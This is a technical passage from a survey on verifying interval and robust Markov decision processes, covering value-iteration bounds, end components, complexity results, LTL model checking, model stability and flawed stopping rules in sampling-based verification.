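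Nature achieves V(s) by playing the minimizing distribution at every visit. These distributions form one ordinary MDP inside the intervals. For the crossing, its transition probabilities are 0.651, 0.250 and 0.099. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove the corresponding result for the best policy. Even if both sides may remember the whole history and randomize, each has an optimal strategy that makes one fixed choice per state.

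### Value iteration from below and from above

Value iteration solves the Bellman equation by starting with value 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then in each round substituting the previous round's values into the right-hand side to get new ones. After n rounds, the value of s is the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal from s within n steps. The values therefore rise towards the robust value and never exceed it.

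A second sequence can start from 1 in every state that is neither forbidden nor cut off from the goal, and decrease towards the robust value. For the crossing with Hoeffding intervals, the gap between the two sequences shrinks quickly.

| Round | From below | From above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.651 | 0.901 |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 0.855 | 0.870 |
| 4 | 0.865 | 0.869 |
| 5 | 0.867 | 0.868 |

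Each round cuts the gap to a quarter of its previous size, because the worst distribution assigns probability 0.25 to staying in s. The solver can stop once the gap is smaller than the desired precision.

The lower sequence alone gives no bound on the remaining error. Solvers commonly stop when a round changes no value by more than a small threshold, such as one millionth. Suppose a state moves to the goal with probability 0.0000001, to a crash with the same probability, and otherwise stays put. Its true value is 0.5, but the first round raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.0000001, so the solver stops and reports that number.

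For a claim such as "the policy reaches the goal with probability at least t", stopping too early is safe, though it gives a looser bound than necessary, because every value in the lower sequence is a valid lower bound. For a claim that the crash probability is at most t, stopping too early can certify a false claim. This claim depends on the largest crash probability over all consistent models, and iteration from below can underestimate it. In the crossing, the largest crash probability is 0.132, but the first round gives only 0.099. Refuting a claim about reaching the goal requires a sound upper bound for the same reason.

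Convergence can be slow even with both sequences. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) gives an MDP on which PRISM and Storm, two widely used verification tools, each needed roughly 300,000 iterations. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) proves convergence for exact arithmetic but notes that floating-point arithmetic does not guarantee it. Rounding lower values down and upper values up keeps both bounds valid, but they may stop changing before they meet.

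### Why the upper bound can get stuck

If the policy has a second action in state s, "wait", which always leads back to s, the robust value is still 0.868 because waiting forever never reaches the goal. But the iteration from above starts with V(s) = 1. In the next round, "wait" has the current value of s, which is 1, and "cross" has only 0.901, so the maximum stays at 1 in this round and every later one.

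The cause is an end component, a set of states in which some choice of actions can keep the system forever. Here the set contains only s. The Bellman equation for s is now V = max(V, 0.651 + 0.250 · V), and every number from 0.868 to 1 solves it. The lower sequence converges to 0.868, while the upper one stops at 1. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that the upper bound often stays at the trivial value of 1 on models with end components. The difficulty arises only in the search for a best policy. Under a given policy that depends only on the current state, any set of non-goal states that the system never leaves has value 0, and the graph search has already found those states.

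Collapsing removes the problem before the iteration starts. The solver merges each end component into a single state and keeps only the actions that can lead out of it. In the example, this deletes "wait". Merging is correct because a policy can move between any two states of an end component with probability 1, so all its states have the same value. Meggendorfer and colleagues extend the method from ordinary MDPs to robust MDPs in which nature cannot change which transitions are possible. Nature cannot block a path in such a model, so whether a run stays in an end component depends only on the policy.

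Deflating leaves the model as it is and corrects the upper values during the iteration. In each round, the solver finds the highest upper value among the actions that lead out of the end component, and lowers the upper value of every state in the component to at most that number. In the example, the only way out is "cross", so the upper value of s falls to 0.901, then 0.876, and on towards 0.868, as in the table.

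Bahmani and colleagues use a third remedy, multiplying the upper value by a factor slightly below 1 in every round. With a factor of 0.999, the upper value in the "wait" example falls below the lower one after about 140 rounds, and the algorithm stops and returns the lower value. This is a valid lower bound, and it comes as close to the robust value as desired if the factor is close enough to 1. But the reduced upper value is no longer an upper bound, so it cannot be used to refute a claim.

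The solver by Meggendorfer and colleagues uses optimistic value iteration, which guesses an upper bound and then checks it. If substituting the guessed values into the equation once raises none of them, they are all true upper bounds, because the equation's smallest solution cannot lie above them. For the crossing, substituting a guess of 0.87 gives 0.651 + 0.250 · 0.87 = 0.8685, which is below 0.87, so the guess is valid. This method saves hundreds of rounds on models where the upper sequence falls slowly.

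### Iterating over policies or over nature's choices

Policy iteration improves a whole policy at a time. The solver starts with any policy and computes its robust value in every state. It then switches each state to the action with the best guaranteed value, based on these values, and repeats until no action changes. An engineer who stops early still has a certificate for the current policy. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, researchers tend to prefer this method for robust models because it solves for the worst-case transition probabilities less often, but there are no extensive experiments to confirm the advantage.

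The older method fixes a policy and computes nature's best response with a linear program that has one variable per corner, so the program can be exponentially large. For this reason, Bahmani and colleagues fix nature's choice instead. Their algorithm picks one feasible distribution for each state and action, which turns the IMDP into an ordinary MDP, and finds the best policy for that MDP by linear programming. It then sorts the next states by the resulting values to find a better response for nature, and repeats until the values stop falling.

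In the earlier example with the "detour" action, nature starts at the observed frequencies, where "detour" always succeeds and "cross" succeeds with probability 0.933. The best policy takes the detour, and s has value 1. Nature then lowers the success probability of "detour" to 0.64 and moves "cross" to its worst distribution. Solving the next linear program gives a policy that chooses "cross", with value 0.865, and a further round changes nothing.

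This algorithm's intermediate values approach the answer from above, so stopping early would overstate the guarantee. On a model with 1,600 states, it converged after about five rounds. Each round took longer than a round of value iteration, and the total running times of the two methods were similar. Rounding errors can make the values alternate between two nearly equal numbers, so the program stops as soon as the sum of the values no longer falls.

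### How hard is the problem?

Certifying a given policy is easier than finding the best one. Once the policy is fixed, only nature's choices remain, and a single linear program of moderate size can find the worst case. The program avoids listing corners by using standard duality, which replaces nature's inner minimization with a few extra variables per transition. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, which grows at most like a fixed power of the input size. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, reports that OpenAI has settled a long-standing question by finding a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, whose number of arithmetic operations does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The worst case for a given policy can therefore be computed in strongly polynomial time, whatever the shape of the intervals.

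Finding the best policy is a game between two players with opposite aims. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, prove that solving rectangular robust MDPs is as hard as solving simple stochastic games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. They assume the input lists the corners of every uncertainty set. The difficulty remains with intervals, because they can also encode these games.

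The problem is still unlikely to be NP-hard, because both answers have short proofs. If some policy guarantees a probability of at least t, that policy is the proof, and a linear program can check it. If no policy does, nature's single worst model is the proof, and solving one ordinary MDP checks it.

In October 2026 the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an internal OpenAI model, included quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic games. Their running time grows faster than any fixed power of the input size but far more slowly than an exponential. These algorithms apply directly to IMDPs whose actions have few next states, such as the crossing with its six corners. When actions have many next states, listing the corners to write the IMDP as a game can take exponential space.

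Asadi and colleagues proved in January 2026 that robust policy iteration finds the exact value and the best policy in strongly polynomial time under three conditions:

- The uncertainty is (s, a)-rectangular.
- Each uncertainty set is an L∞ ball, which allows every probability for a given state and action to differ from its estimate by at most the same amount.
- The objective is a discounted sum of costs, in which each step counts for a fixed fraction γ of the one before, and γ does not vary with the input.

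Hoeffding intervals with equal shares of the error budget satisfy the second condition, since all next states of an action have the same half-width, but Clopper-Pearson intervals do not. Reachability fails the third condition because it has no discount. Adding a discount factor γ would still give a valid lower bound, since it in effect assumes that every step ends the run in failure with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the bound for the crossing drops from 0.868 to 0.857. For a robot that needs a thousand steps to reach its goal, the same discount would make the bound useless.

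### Tools and model sizes

PRISM and Storm both check interval models, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes PRISM's support as slightly more advanced. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti built a dedicated Julia package, which they present in *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024). On a CPU, it ran on average two to four times as fast as PRISM and bmdp-tool. On a GPU, it was orders of magnitude faster for the larger models. It can also calculate with exact fractions, which removes rounding errors but is slower.

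Meggendorfer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl stop iterating on interval models without guaranteeing the precision of the result. Their prototype extends PET, a solver for MDPs and stochastic games, and computes sound lower and upper bounds. It accepts intervals, L1 balls and several other uncertainty sets, and it solved models with a million states in under a minute on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

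The amount of computation depends on the number of transitions as well as the number of states, because each update goes through all the next states of an action. Bahmani and colleagues tested their two algorithms on spacecraft models with up to 7,200 states and 6 million transitions. Their largest drone model had only 2,430 states but 14.9 million transitions, more than 6,000 per state.

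## Which temporal properties can be checked, and what if a transition might not exist?

The algorithms described so far compute the worst-case probability of reaching a goal. Many requirements, such as returning to a charging station again and again, concern runs that never end. Solvers add a little memory to the model, which reduces satisfying such a requirement to reaching certain states. This is straightforward in an interval model as long as nature cannot set a transition's probability to zero.

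### From formula to automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for requirements on whole runs. Its formulas combine state labels with "and", "or", "not" and four temporal operators:

- X a: a holds at the next step.
- F a: a holds now or at some later step.
- G a: a holds now and at every later step.
- a U b: b holds eventually, and a holds at every step before that.

The reach-avoid property is (not crash) U goal. Operators can be nested. For example, GF charge means the robot charges infinitely often, and FG upright means a pendulum stays upright from some point on. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses FG upright for the standard control task of swinging up a pendulum.

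Software translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of a run one by one and updates its state each time. The run never ends, so acceptance depends on what occurs infinitely often. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. In a parity automaton, each state has a number, called a colour, and the automaton accepts a run if the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. FG upright needs only two colours, 0 when the pendulum is upright and 1 when it is not. If the pendulum eventually stays upright forever, 0 is the only colour that occurs infinitely often, so the automaton accepts.

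The automaton's states serve as memory. For "visit A infinitely often and visit B infinitely often", a Büchi automaton records a visit to A, then a visit to B, and enters its accepting state each time it has recorded both.

### The product with the interval model

The product pairs each state s of the IMDP with each state q of the automaton. When the system moves from s to s′, the automaton reads a label and moves too, and the combined step keeps the interval of the system's move. The product is therefore another IMDP. Bahmani and colleagues prove that, with a deterministic automaton, the probability that the product accepts equals the probability that the original system satisfies the formula, for any policy and any behavior of nature.

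A policy for the product chooses its action from the pair (s, q). To use the policy on the real system, the engineer runs the automaton alongside the system and looks up the automaton's current state q. A patrolling robot, for example, turns left at a junction when the automaton is waiting for A and right at the same junction when it is waiting for B.

Suppose the crossing must succeed within two tries. The automaton counts the tries, so the product contains two copies of s, one for each try. With the Hoeffding intervals, the second-try copy has value 0.651, because only an arrival counts as success, and the first-try copy has value 0.651 + 0.250 · 0.651 = 0.814.

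For requirements on infinite runs, the product reduces the problem to reachability. With probability 1, the states that a run of a finite MDP visits infinitely often form an end component. In a product with a Büchi automaton, an end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state, since the policy can then keep returning to that state. The maximum probability of satisfying the formula therefore equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component.

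Suppose the component has n states and every transition in it has a lower bound of at least ℓ > 0. From any state in the component, the policy can try to follow a path of at most n steps to the accepting state, and it succeeds with probability at least ℓⁿ, even if nature changes the probabilities at every step. The probability of k failures in a row is at most (1 − ℓⁿ)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows, so the run visits the accepting state infinitely often with probability 1. The remaining step is to compute the worst-case probability of reaching the component, using value iteration with the end-component repairs already described.

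### A property with memory can loosen the bound

Nature can also use the automaton's memory when choosing transition probabilities. For example, suppose the system moves left from a state with probability p and right with probability 1 − p, and the data put p between 0.4 and 0.6. The system visits the state twice, and the requirement is that it move left the first time and right the second.

If p is fixed, the requirement holds with probability p(1 − p), which lies between 0.24 and 0.25 over the interval. The product has one copy of the state for the first visit and another for the second. The solver treats these as unrelated states, so nature can choose p = 0.4 in the first and p = 0.6 in the second, which gives a lower bound of 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16. The opposite choice gives an upper bound of 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36, so both bounds are sound but not tight.

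Repetition makes this worse. If the system has to go left and then right ten times, the lower bound is too small by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. More data helps by narrowing the interval. For an interval of width w centred on 1/2, the gap for a single pair of moves is w/2 − w²/2, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to w. Requiring the same p in every copy would remove the gap, but it would also link the copies and so destroy the rectangularity that the efficient algorithms depend on.

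Plain reachability has no such gap, as the previous section showed. The two-try crossing has no gap either: its product has two copies of s, but the same distribution is worst in both.

### PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a branching-time logic, so its formulas describe states instead of single runs, and one probability claim can contain another. An example is "wherever the robot goes, it can still get back to the charger with probability at least 0.9". The checker first finds and labels the states where the inner claim holds, then uses that label to check the outer claim. For this example, each stage is an ordinary reachability problem.

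Puggelli, Li, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia showed in 2013 that PCTL verification takes polynomial time for MDPs with convex uncertainty sets, which include intervals. *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs* (2014) cites this as the main complexity result. A PCTL claim about such a model usually means that the property holds for every policy and every choice by nature. The checker can therefore look for the worst case over both together, without solving a game between them. Finding a policy that satisfies a claim is a different and harder problem.

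### Stable and unstable models

Bahmani and colleagues call an IMDP stable if every transition has either a lower bound above zero or an upper bound of zero. In an unstable IMDP, at least one transition has a lower bound of zero and an upper bound above zero, so nature can decide whether that transition exists.

Suppose the crossing is changed so that the robot drives back to s after each arrival and must reach the goal infinitely often. This requirement has probability 1 if the crash probability is exactly 0, but probability 0 if the crash probability is even slightly positive, because the robot will eventually crash. After 1,000 tries, the lower bound on the crash probability is 0.001, so every consistent model gives the requirement probability 0. If that lower bound were 0, the IMDP would give only the trivial bounds of 0 and 1 on the requirement's probability.

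In a stable IMDP, all consistent models have the same transitions and therefore the same end components. The solver can find the accepting end components from the transition graph alone, as in an ordinary MDP, and then solve the robust reachability problem. In an unstable IMDP, nature can create an end component by giving the transitions that leave it zero probability, and satisfying the property is no longer equivalent to reaching a state from which it is certain to be satisfied.

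A small model illustrates the difference, using numbers from an example by Bahmani and colleagues. The system must either visit state v infinitely often or end in "success". In v, action a leads either back to v or to a junction, and the probability interval for each transition runs from 0 to 1. The junction leads to success with probability 2/3 and to failure with probability 1/3. Action b leads directly to success with probability 1/3 and to failure with probability 2/3.

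Always playing a satisfies the requirement with probability at least 2/3. If nature sends the system back to v forever, the system visits v infinitely often, and otherwise it reaches the junction. But a solver that maximizes the guaranteed probability of reaching "success" returns b, with a value of 1/3, because nature could loop forever under a. If the probability of moving to the junction had a lower bound of 0.01, endless looping would have probability 0, and both calculations would give 2/3.

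The general case is a stochastic parity game. The policy chooses an action, nature chooses a distribution at a corner of the feasible set, and the next state is drawn from that distribution. The policy wins if the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is even; otherwise nature wins.

### Which automata are safe to use

Many compact automata are nondeterministic, meaning that they sometimes allow several next states and accept if at least one sequence of choices succeeds. For FG upright, a small Büchi automaton waits for a while, then switches to a state from which it rejects if the pendulum ever falls again. In the product, the policy decides when to switch.

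In an ordinary MDP this does no harm, because the policy can wait to guess until the run is in an end component where the pendulum stays upright. Automata that always give the right value in this way are called good-for-MDPs.

In an unstable IMDP, nature can choose the transition probabilities after seeing whether the policy has bet. Suppose the pendulum is upright in state x and falls to state y with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1, otherwise staying in x. From y it always rises to state z and stays upright forever. Every run satisfies FG upright, since the pendulum falls at most once. In the product, however, if the policy bets in x that the pendulum will stay upright, nature makes it fall. If the policy waits to bet until z, nature keeps the pendulum in x forever, so the policy never bets. The product therefore has value 0, although the true value is 1. If the probability of falling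 were at least 0.01, the pendulum would reach z with probability 1, and the policy could safely bet there.

Unstable IMDPs therefore need good-for-games automata, whose choices can always be made correctly from the past alone. Deterministic automata qualify because they have no choices to make, and the two-colour parity automaton gives the right value of 1 in the pendulum example. But deterministic automata can be much larger. Converting a Büchi automaton with s states into a deterministic parity automaton can take on the order of (s!)² states and 2s + 1 colours, or about 14,400 states for s = 5.

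An engineer who uses the wrong method on an unstable model still gets a valid lower bound on the robust value. Any run that the nondeterministic automaton accepts satisfies the formula, and any run that reaches a state of certain success can go on to succeed. Both shortcuts can therefore only underestimate the value, as when they give 0 instead of 1 or 1/3 instead of 2/3. Their upper bounds are not valid, so the engineer cannot use them to refute a claim.

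### Complexity and experiments

A qualitative question is whether the best guaranteed probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1. Bahmani and colleagues show that, for stable IMDPs, this can be answered in time polynomial in the sizes of the model and the automaton if the automaton is good-for-MDPs. For an arbitrary nondeterministic Büchi automaton, the time is still polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the size of the automaton.

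For general IMDPs, the qualitative question is EXPTIME-complete when the property is a nondeterministic Büchi automaton and 2EXPTIME-complete when it is an LTL formula. The matching lower bounds already hold for ordinary MDPs, so most of this difficulty comes from the property. Bahmani and colleagues place the quantitative question, whether the value is at least t, in UEXPTIME ∩ coUEXPTIME, so either answer has a unique proof that can be checked in exponential time. One can also refute a claim of "at least t" by guessing nature's strategy and checking it in time polynomial in the size of the IMDP and exponential in the size of the automaton.

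Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, avoid writing out the game corner by corner. They start from a product that already has colours and make no assumption about stability. For a policy that depends only on the product state, their method finds the exact worst case in polynomial time:

1. Find the largest sets of states in which nature can hold the run forever while still visiting every state in the set.
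2. If the highest colour in such a set is odd, nature can violate the property there with probability 1. If it is even, remove the states of that colour and search the rest of the set again.
3. Use linear programming to find the highest probability with which nature can reach one of the losing sets. The policy's robust value is 1 minus that probability.

Deciding whether the best policy meets a given threshold is in NP ∩ coNP and is at least as hard as solving stochastic parity games. An earlier paper, *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025), answered the probability-1 question without structural assumptions.

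The exact method for general models has so far handled fairly small ones. With a two-minute limit per run, Asadi and colleagues used it to solve inventory models of up to about 1,200 states, while a solver that builds the explicit game timed out at a few hundred. On a grid world with at most three next states per action, the explicit game had few corners, and the solver that builds it was about ten times faster than the exact method and handled more than 10,000 states.

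Bahmani and colleagues ran their stable-model algorithms on the drone and spacecraft models mentioned earlier, the largest of which has 14.9 million transitions. The drone must reach a target despite disturbances, and the spacecraft must follow a trajectory. The team checked every model for stability first, so the experiments do not cover the unstable case.

The experiments covered a range of LTL formulas, each translated into a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton. Plain reachability was among the properties that took the least computation, and "eventually stay at the target forever, and never deadlock" was consistently among those that took the most. The experiments also included properties of the form "if these events happen infinitely often, then so do those", which engineers use to state what a controller must achieve under assumptions about its surroundings. The graph search took little time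 compared with computing the probabilities.

### Are learned models stable?

Bahmani and colleagues conclude that IMDPs from model-based reinforcement learning "naturally satisfy" stability, because every observed transition has a positive probability in the learned model. The observed frequencies are positive, but the intervals around them can still include zero.

In the running example, 1,000 tries with 50 crashes gave a Hoeffding interval for the crash probability that starts at 0.001. With 900 tries and the same frequencies, the half-width would be 0.052, which is more than the crash frequency of 0.05, so the lower bound would be zero and the model unstable. At these frequencies, it takes about 960 tries to get a stable model with Hoeffding's inequality.

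A Clopper-Pearson interval has a positive lower bound after a single observation of a transition, and 45 crashes in 900 tries would give a lower bound of about 0.034. But an unobserved transition gets a lower bound of zero and a positive upper bound with either method. Large models are likely to have many such transitions in rarely visited states. Deleting them would make the model stable, but if one exists in the real system, the learned set would no longer contain the true MDP and the guarantee would no longer hold.

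If the engineer knows which transitions exist and knows a lower bound p_min on all nonzero transition probabilities, the engineer can soundly raise the lower end of any interval that starts below p_min to p_min. With p_min = 0.01, the crash interval after 900 tries would run from 0.01 to 0.102, and the model would be stable again.

The method used to build a model from a continuous system also matters. According to Bahmani and colleagues, a system with known linear dynamics and unknown noise yields a stable model if there are enough samples, because the dynamics determine which transitions exist. For unknown nonlinear dynamics, the method they describe can include transitions that never appear in the data and whose intervals can start at zero.

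### What finite data cannot settle

The coin tosses in the first section showed why finite data cannot guarantee a precise answer for endless runs unless the support or p_min is known. Yang and colleagues use two MDPs to extend this point to choosing a policy. In both, an agent starts in state g and has two actions. One action moves to the target h with probability p, the other moves to a dead end q with probability p, and both otherwise stay in g. The MDPs differ only in which action can reach h, and the agent does not know which MDP it is in.

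The right action reaches h with probability 1, and the wrong one never does. Until the agent has seen a transition out of g, it can only guess which action is right. The probability of seeing one in N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 0.1% for p = 0.000001 and N = 1,000. For any N, a small enough p makes this probability arbitrarily close to zero.

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. The property "a holds for the first two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually h" and "never q" do not. Their definition of PAC-learnable allows the number of samples to depend on the precision, the confidence and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities.

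Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety properties. They attribute the difficulty to the fact that a tiny change in a transition probability can make the value jump. An action that keeps the system safe with probability 1 at every step satisfies "always safe" with probability 1, but an action that does so with probability 0.999999999 satisfies it with probability 0. The value under discounted rewards doesn't jump this way, because the distant future counts for little, and PAC algorithms exist for them.

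These theorems rule out guaranteeing a given precision after a set number of samples, but valid bounds are still possible. If the engineer suspects that "cross" might have outcomes other than the three on the list, they can add a fourth, "anything else", before the first try and count it as a failure. If it never occurs in 1,000 tries, its Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 0.005 with the error budget split four ways. The guaranteed probability of reaching the goal then falls slightly, from 0.906 to 0.898, which is enough to leave the claim "at least 0.9" undecided again. For the robot that must reach the goal infinitely often, the same fourth outcome would keep the lower bound at 0 however many tries were made, even if the real robot never failed.

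An engineer who knows the support, meaning which transitions have nonzero probability, can keep sampling until the bounds are close enough, using intervals that allow for repeated checks. The number of samples needed is still unknown in advance, because rare transitions take longer to measure. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, bound the number of samples by assuming a known recurrence time instead of a known support. The recurrence time is roughly how long a run must be to show its long-run behavior.

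### Inferring the support from p_min

If p_min is known, the experimenter can infer the support from the data. If a state and action have a next state that has not yet appeared, its probability is at least p_min, so the probabilities of the next states already seen sum to at most 1 − p_min. The experimenter can therefore stop looking for new next states once the lower bounds for those already seen sum to more than 1 − p_min. If a next state were still missing, at least one of the intervals would be wrong, and the error budget already accounts for that possibility.

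Kueffner and colleagues give this condition with "at least" in place of "more than", which matters only when the two sides are equal. Meggendorfer and colleagues print it as a sum "greater than p_min", which must be a slip. Suppose p_min = 0.01 and the first ten tries give eight arrivals at the goal and two stays. The Hoeffding lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal in one try would be 0.31, which exceeds 0.01, so the printed rule would rule out crashes. But even with a crash probability of 0.05, ten tries contain no crash about 60% of the time.

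The correct condition takes many samples to meet. It requires the Clopper-Pearson lower bounds to reach a sum of 0.99, but after 1,000 tries of "cross" they sum to 0.664 + 0.218 + 0.035 = 0.917. At the same frequencies, the sum would pass 0.99 only after roughly 70,000 tries, because the three probabilities have to be known to within a total of 0.01.

Directly bounding the probability of missing a next state is much faster if the number of tries is fixed in advance. With p_min = 0.01, the probability that 1,000 tries all miss a particular possible next state is at most about 1 in 23,000, as calculated earlier. An action has at most 100 possible next states, so by the union bound the probability that any is missing is at most about 0.004. Subtracting this from the engineer's error budget of 0.05 leaves about 0.046 for the intervals.

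*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) uses a count of this kind to check LTL on Markov chains, which are MDPs with a single action per state. The method follows each run until it seems to be caught in a closed set of states. If a state in the set had an exit, the run would take it with probability at least p_min on each visit to that state. With p_min = 0.01, the probability of 500 visits without taking the exit is below 0.007, so about 500 visits to each state in the set give 99% confidence that the set is closed. In the paper's example, overlooking one exit would change the probability of reaching the target from 1 to 0.5.

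In an MDP, the experimenter must do this for every state and action that the samples reach. Kueffner and colleagues suggest allocating, for instance, half the error budget to the support and the rest to the probabilities. If the number of states is also unknown, the support's share must be divided so that some always remains for new states, such as half of it for the first 1,000 states, a quarter for the next 1,000, and so on.

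## When may sampling stop without breaking the guarantee?

The engineer at the crossing chose the number of tries in advance. Usually nobody knows beforehand how many tries will be enough, so most tools repeat four steps:

1. Sample the system and add the observed transitions to the counts.
2. Infer an interval for each transition probability, which gives an IMDP.
3. Solve the IMDP for a lower and an upper bound on the value.
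4. Stop if the bounds are less than ε apart. Otherwise return to step 1.

In this loop, the data collected so far determine how much more to collect, and intervals built for a fixed sample size do not allow for that. Kueffner and colleagues examined seven published methods that use the loop and concluded that six have invalid correctness proofs.

### The 2019 algorithm

The seventh method is the algorithm of Ashok and colleagues, which computes reachability probabilities in MDPs and in stochastic games. It samples runs from the initial state. Round i goes as follows:

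1. Simulate a batch of runs (10,000 in the experiments). In the first round, choose actions at random. In later rounds, always choose an action with the highest current upper bound.
2. End each run when it reaches the goal or is almost certainly stuck in an end component.
3. Spend δ/2ⁱ of the error budget on this round and divide it among the transitions. Their number is unknown in a black box, so assume that every action has 1/p_min next states, the largest number possible.
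4. Use Hoeffding's inequality to compute a lower bound on each transition probability.
5. Reset the value bounds to 0 and 1, then run value iteration from below and from above for a limited number of steps, deflating end components along the way.
6. Stop if the bounds at the initial state are less than ε apart.

The shares δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on add up to δ, so by the union bound the probability that all rounds are correct is at least 1 − δ.

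The rule for choosing actions favors those with high upper bounds. Such an action is either good or little explored, and more tries are useful in both cases. Large parts of a model may never need a visit. On a model with 27,766 states, the algorithm found the exact value in the grey-box setting after visiting 7% of the states.

In a black box, the algorithm detects end components by counting tries, as Daca and colleagues do for Markov chains. It treats a set of states as an end component once every action that seems to stay inside the set has been tried at least ln(δ_T)/ln(1 − p_min) times, where δ_T is the share of the budget for one transition. With p_min = 0.01 and δ_T = 0.0167, the threshold is 408 tries. The counts carry over between runs, so later runs can often stop at once.

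The published proof reserves no budget for overlooked exits, on the grounds that an overlooked exit would also make a probability bound wrong. This reasoning uses an inequality that fails for small p_min. With p_min = 0.01, the inequality would require 0.01 to be greater than 0.07. Reserving half the budget for overlooked exits would repair the proof.

The update in step 5 is simpler than the sorting method described earlier. It gives each observed next state its lower probability bound, then assigns the leftover probability a value of 0 for the lower value bound and 1 for the upper one. Suppose an action can lead to the goal or a dead end, and in five tries it reaches the goal once and the dead end four times. With δ_T = 0.1, the half-width is 0.48, so the dead end's lower probability bound is 0.32 and the upper value bound falls from 1 to 0.68. A 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues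 would need more than a billion steps before its first update on this example.

This simpler update gives a looser bound because it ignores the upper ends of the intervals. For the crossing, with the whole budget used at once, it gives 0.823, while sorting gives 0.868 from the same counts.

Ashok and colleagues ran the algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmark problems. The table shows the remaining distance between the bounds for five of those problems.

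| Model | States | Grey box | Black box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| rabin-3 | 27,766 | 0 | 0.026 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0 | 0.867 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 |

In the grey-box setting, the distance fell below 0.01 on 15 of the 16 problems. In the black-box setting, it fell below 0.1 on only six, and the algorithm learned nothing on five.

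In all eight problems with a distance of 0 in the grey-box setting, the true value is 1. Whether a goal can be reached with probability 1 depends only on which transitions exist, so these results show how much it helps to know the support, but they are little evidence of how precisely the algorithm estimates probabilities. Small models can also be hard. On a 41-state Markov chain designed to make value iteration slow, the grey-box bounds after 30 minutes were 0.109 and 0.987, around a true value of 0.7.

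The algorithm can stop at any time and return bounds that hold with confidence 1 − δ, but the bounds are not guaranteed to be close together. Ashok and colleagues prove that some schedule of batch sizes reaches any desired precision, but it requires infeasibly many runs, and the proof covers only a version with wider, two-sided intervals. They leave open whether the version they tested converges. Kueffner and colleagues later found that the original code did not divide the error budget properly, so the distances in the table may be somewhat too small.

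### How repeated looks break the guarantee

The other six methods use the full budget δ in every round. Their proofs assume that only the last round matters because the loop discards earlier results, even though those results determine which round is last.

Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step MDP. In state s₁, action a leads to s₂ with probability p and to a dead end otherwise. In s₂, action b leads to the goal with probability 1. The value of s₁ is therefore p.

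An interval for p may miss p exactly 5% of the time at any one sample size. If the engineer computes such an interval after each of ten equal, large batches, at least one of the ten misses p in about 19% of experiments. The effect on the certificate depends on the stopping rule. If p is just below 0.9 and the engineer stops as soon as the lower end exceeds 0.9, every such stop certifies the false claim that p is above 0.9. This happens in almost 10% of experiments with ten checks, compared with 2.5% with a single check.

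With unlimited looks, a miss is certain. By the law of the iterated logarithm, which Khinchin proved in 1924, the observed frequency keeps returning to a distance of about

√( 2p(1 − p) · ln ln N / N )

from p, infinitely often. The half-width of a fixed-size interval is a constant divided by √N. Because ln ln N grows without limit, the swings eventually exceed the half-width, however large the constant is. Kueffner and colleagues prove that for p = 1/2 and small enough δ, the interval misses p at some sample size with probability 1. Their proof covers every interval that contains the observed frequency and shrinks at the usual rate, including Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson.

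A stopping rule based on precision can fail completely. Suppose the sampler tries action a repeatedly but tries action b so rarely that b's interval still runs from 0 to 1. The value interval then runs from 0 to U, where U is the upper end of the interval for a. If the requested precision ε equals the true value p, the loop stops the first time U < p, which is exactly when the interval excludes p. The loop eventually stops with probability 1, and every certificate it produces is false.

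The six methods with this flaw cover a range of problems:

- *Guaranteed trade-offs in dynamic information flow tracking games* (Weininger and colleagues, 2021)
- *PAC statistical model checking of mean payoff in discrete- and continuous-time MDP* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2022)
- *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, when used with PAC intervals
- *Strategy synthesis in Markov decision processes under limited sampling access* (Baier and colleagues, 2023)
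- *Robust control for dynamical systems with non-Gaussian noise via formal abstractions* (Badings and colleagues, 2023)
- the algorithm for LTL objectives by Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi

Weininger and Wienhöft, two of the four researchers who reported the error, are themselves authors of papers on this list.

### How serious is the error in practice?

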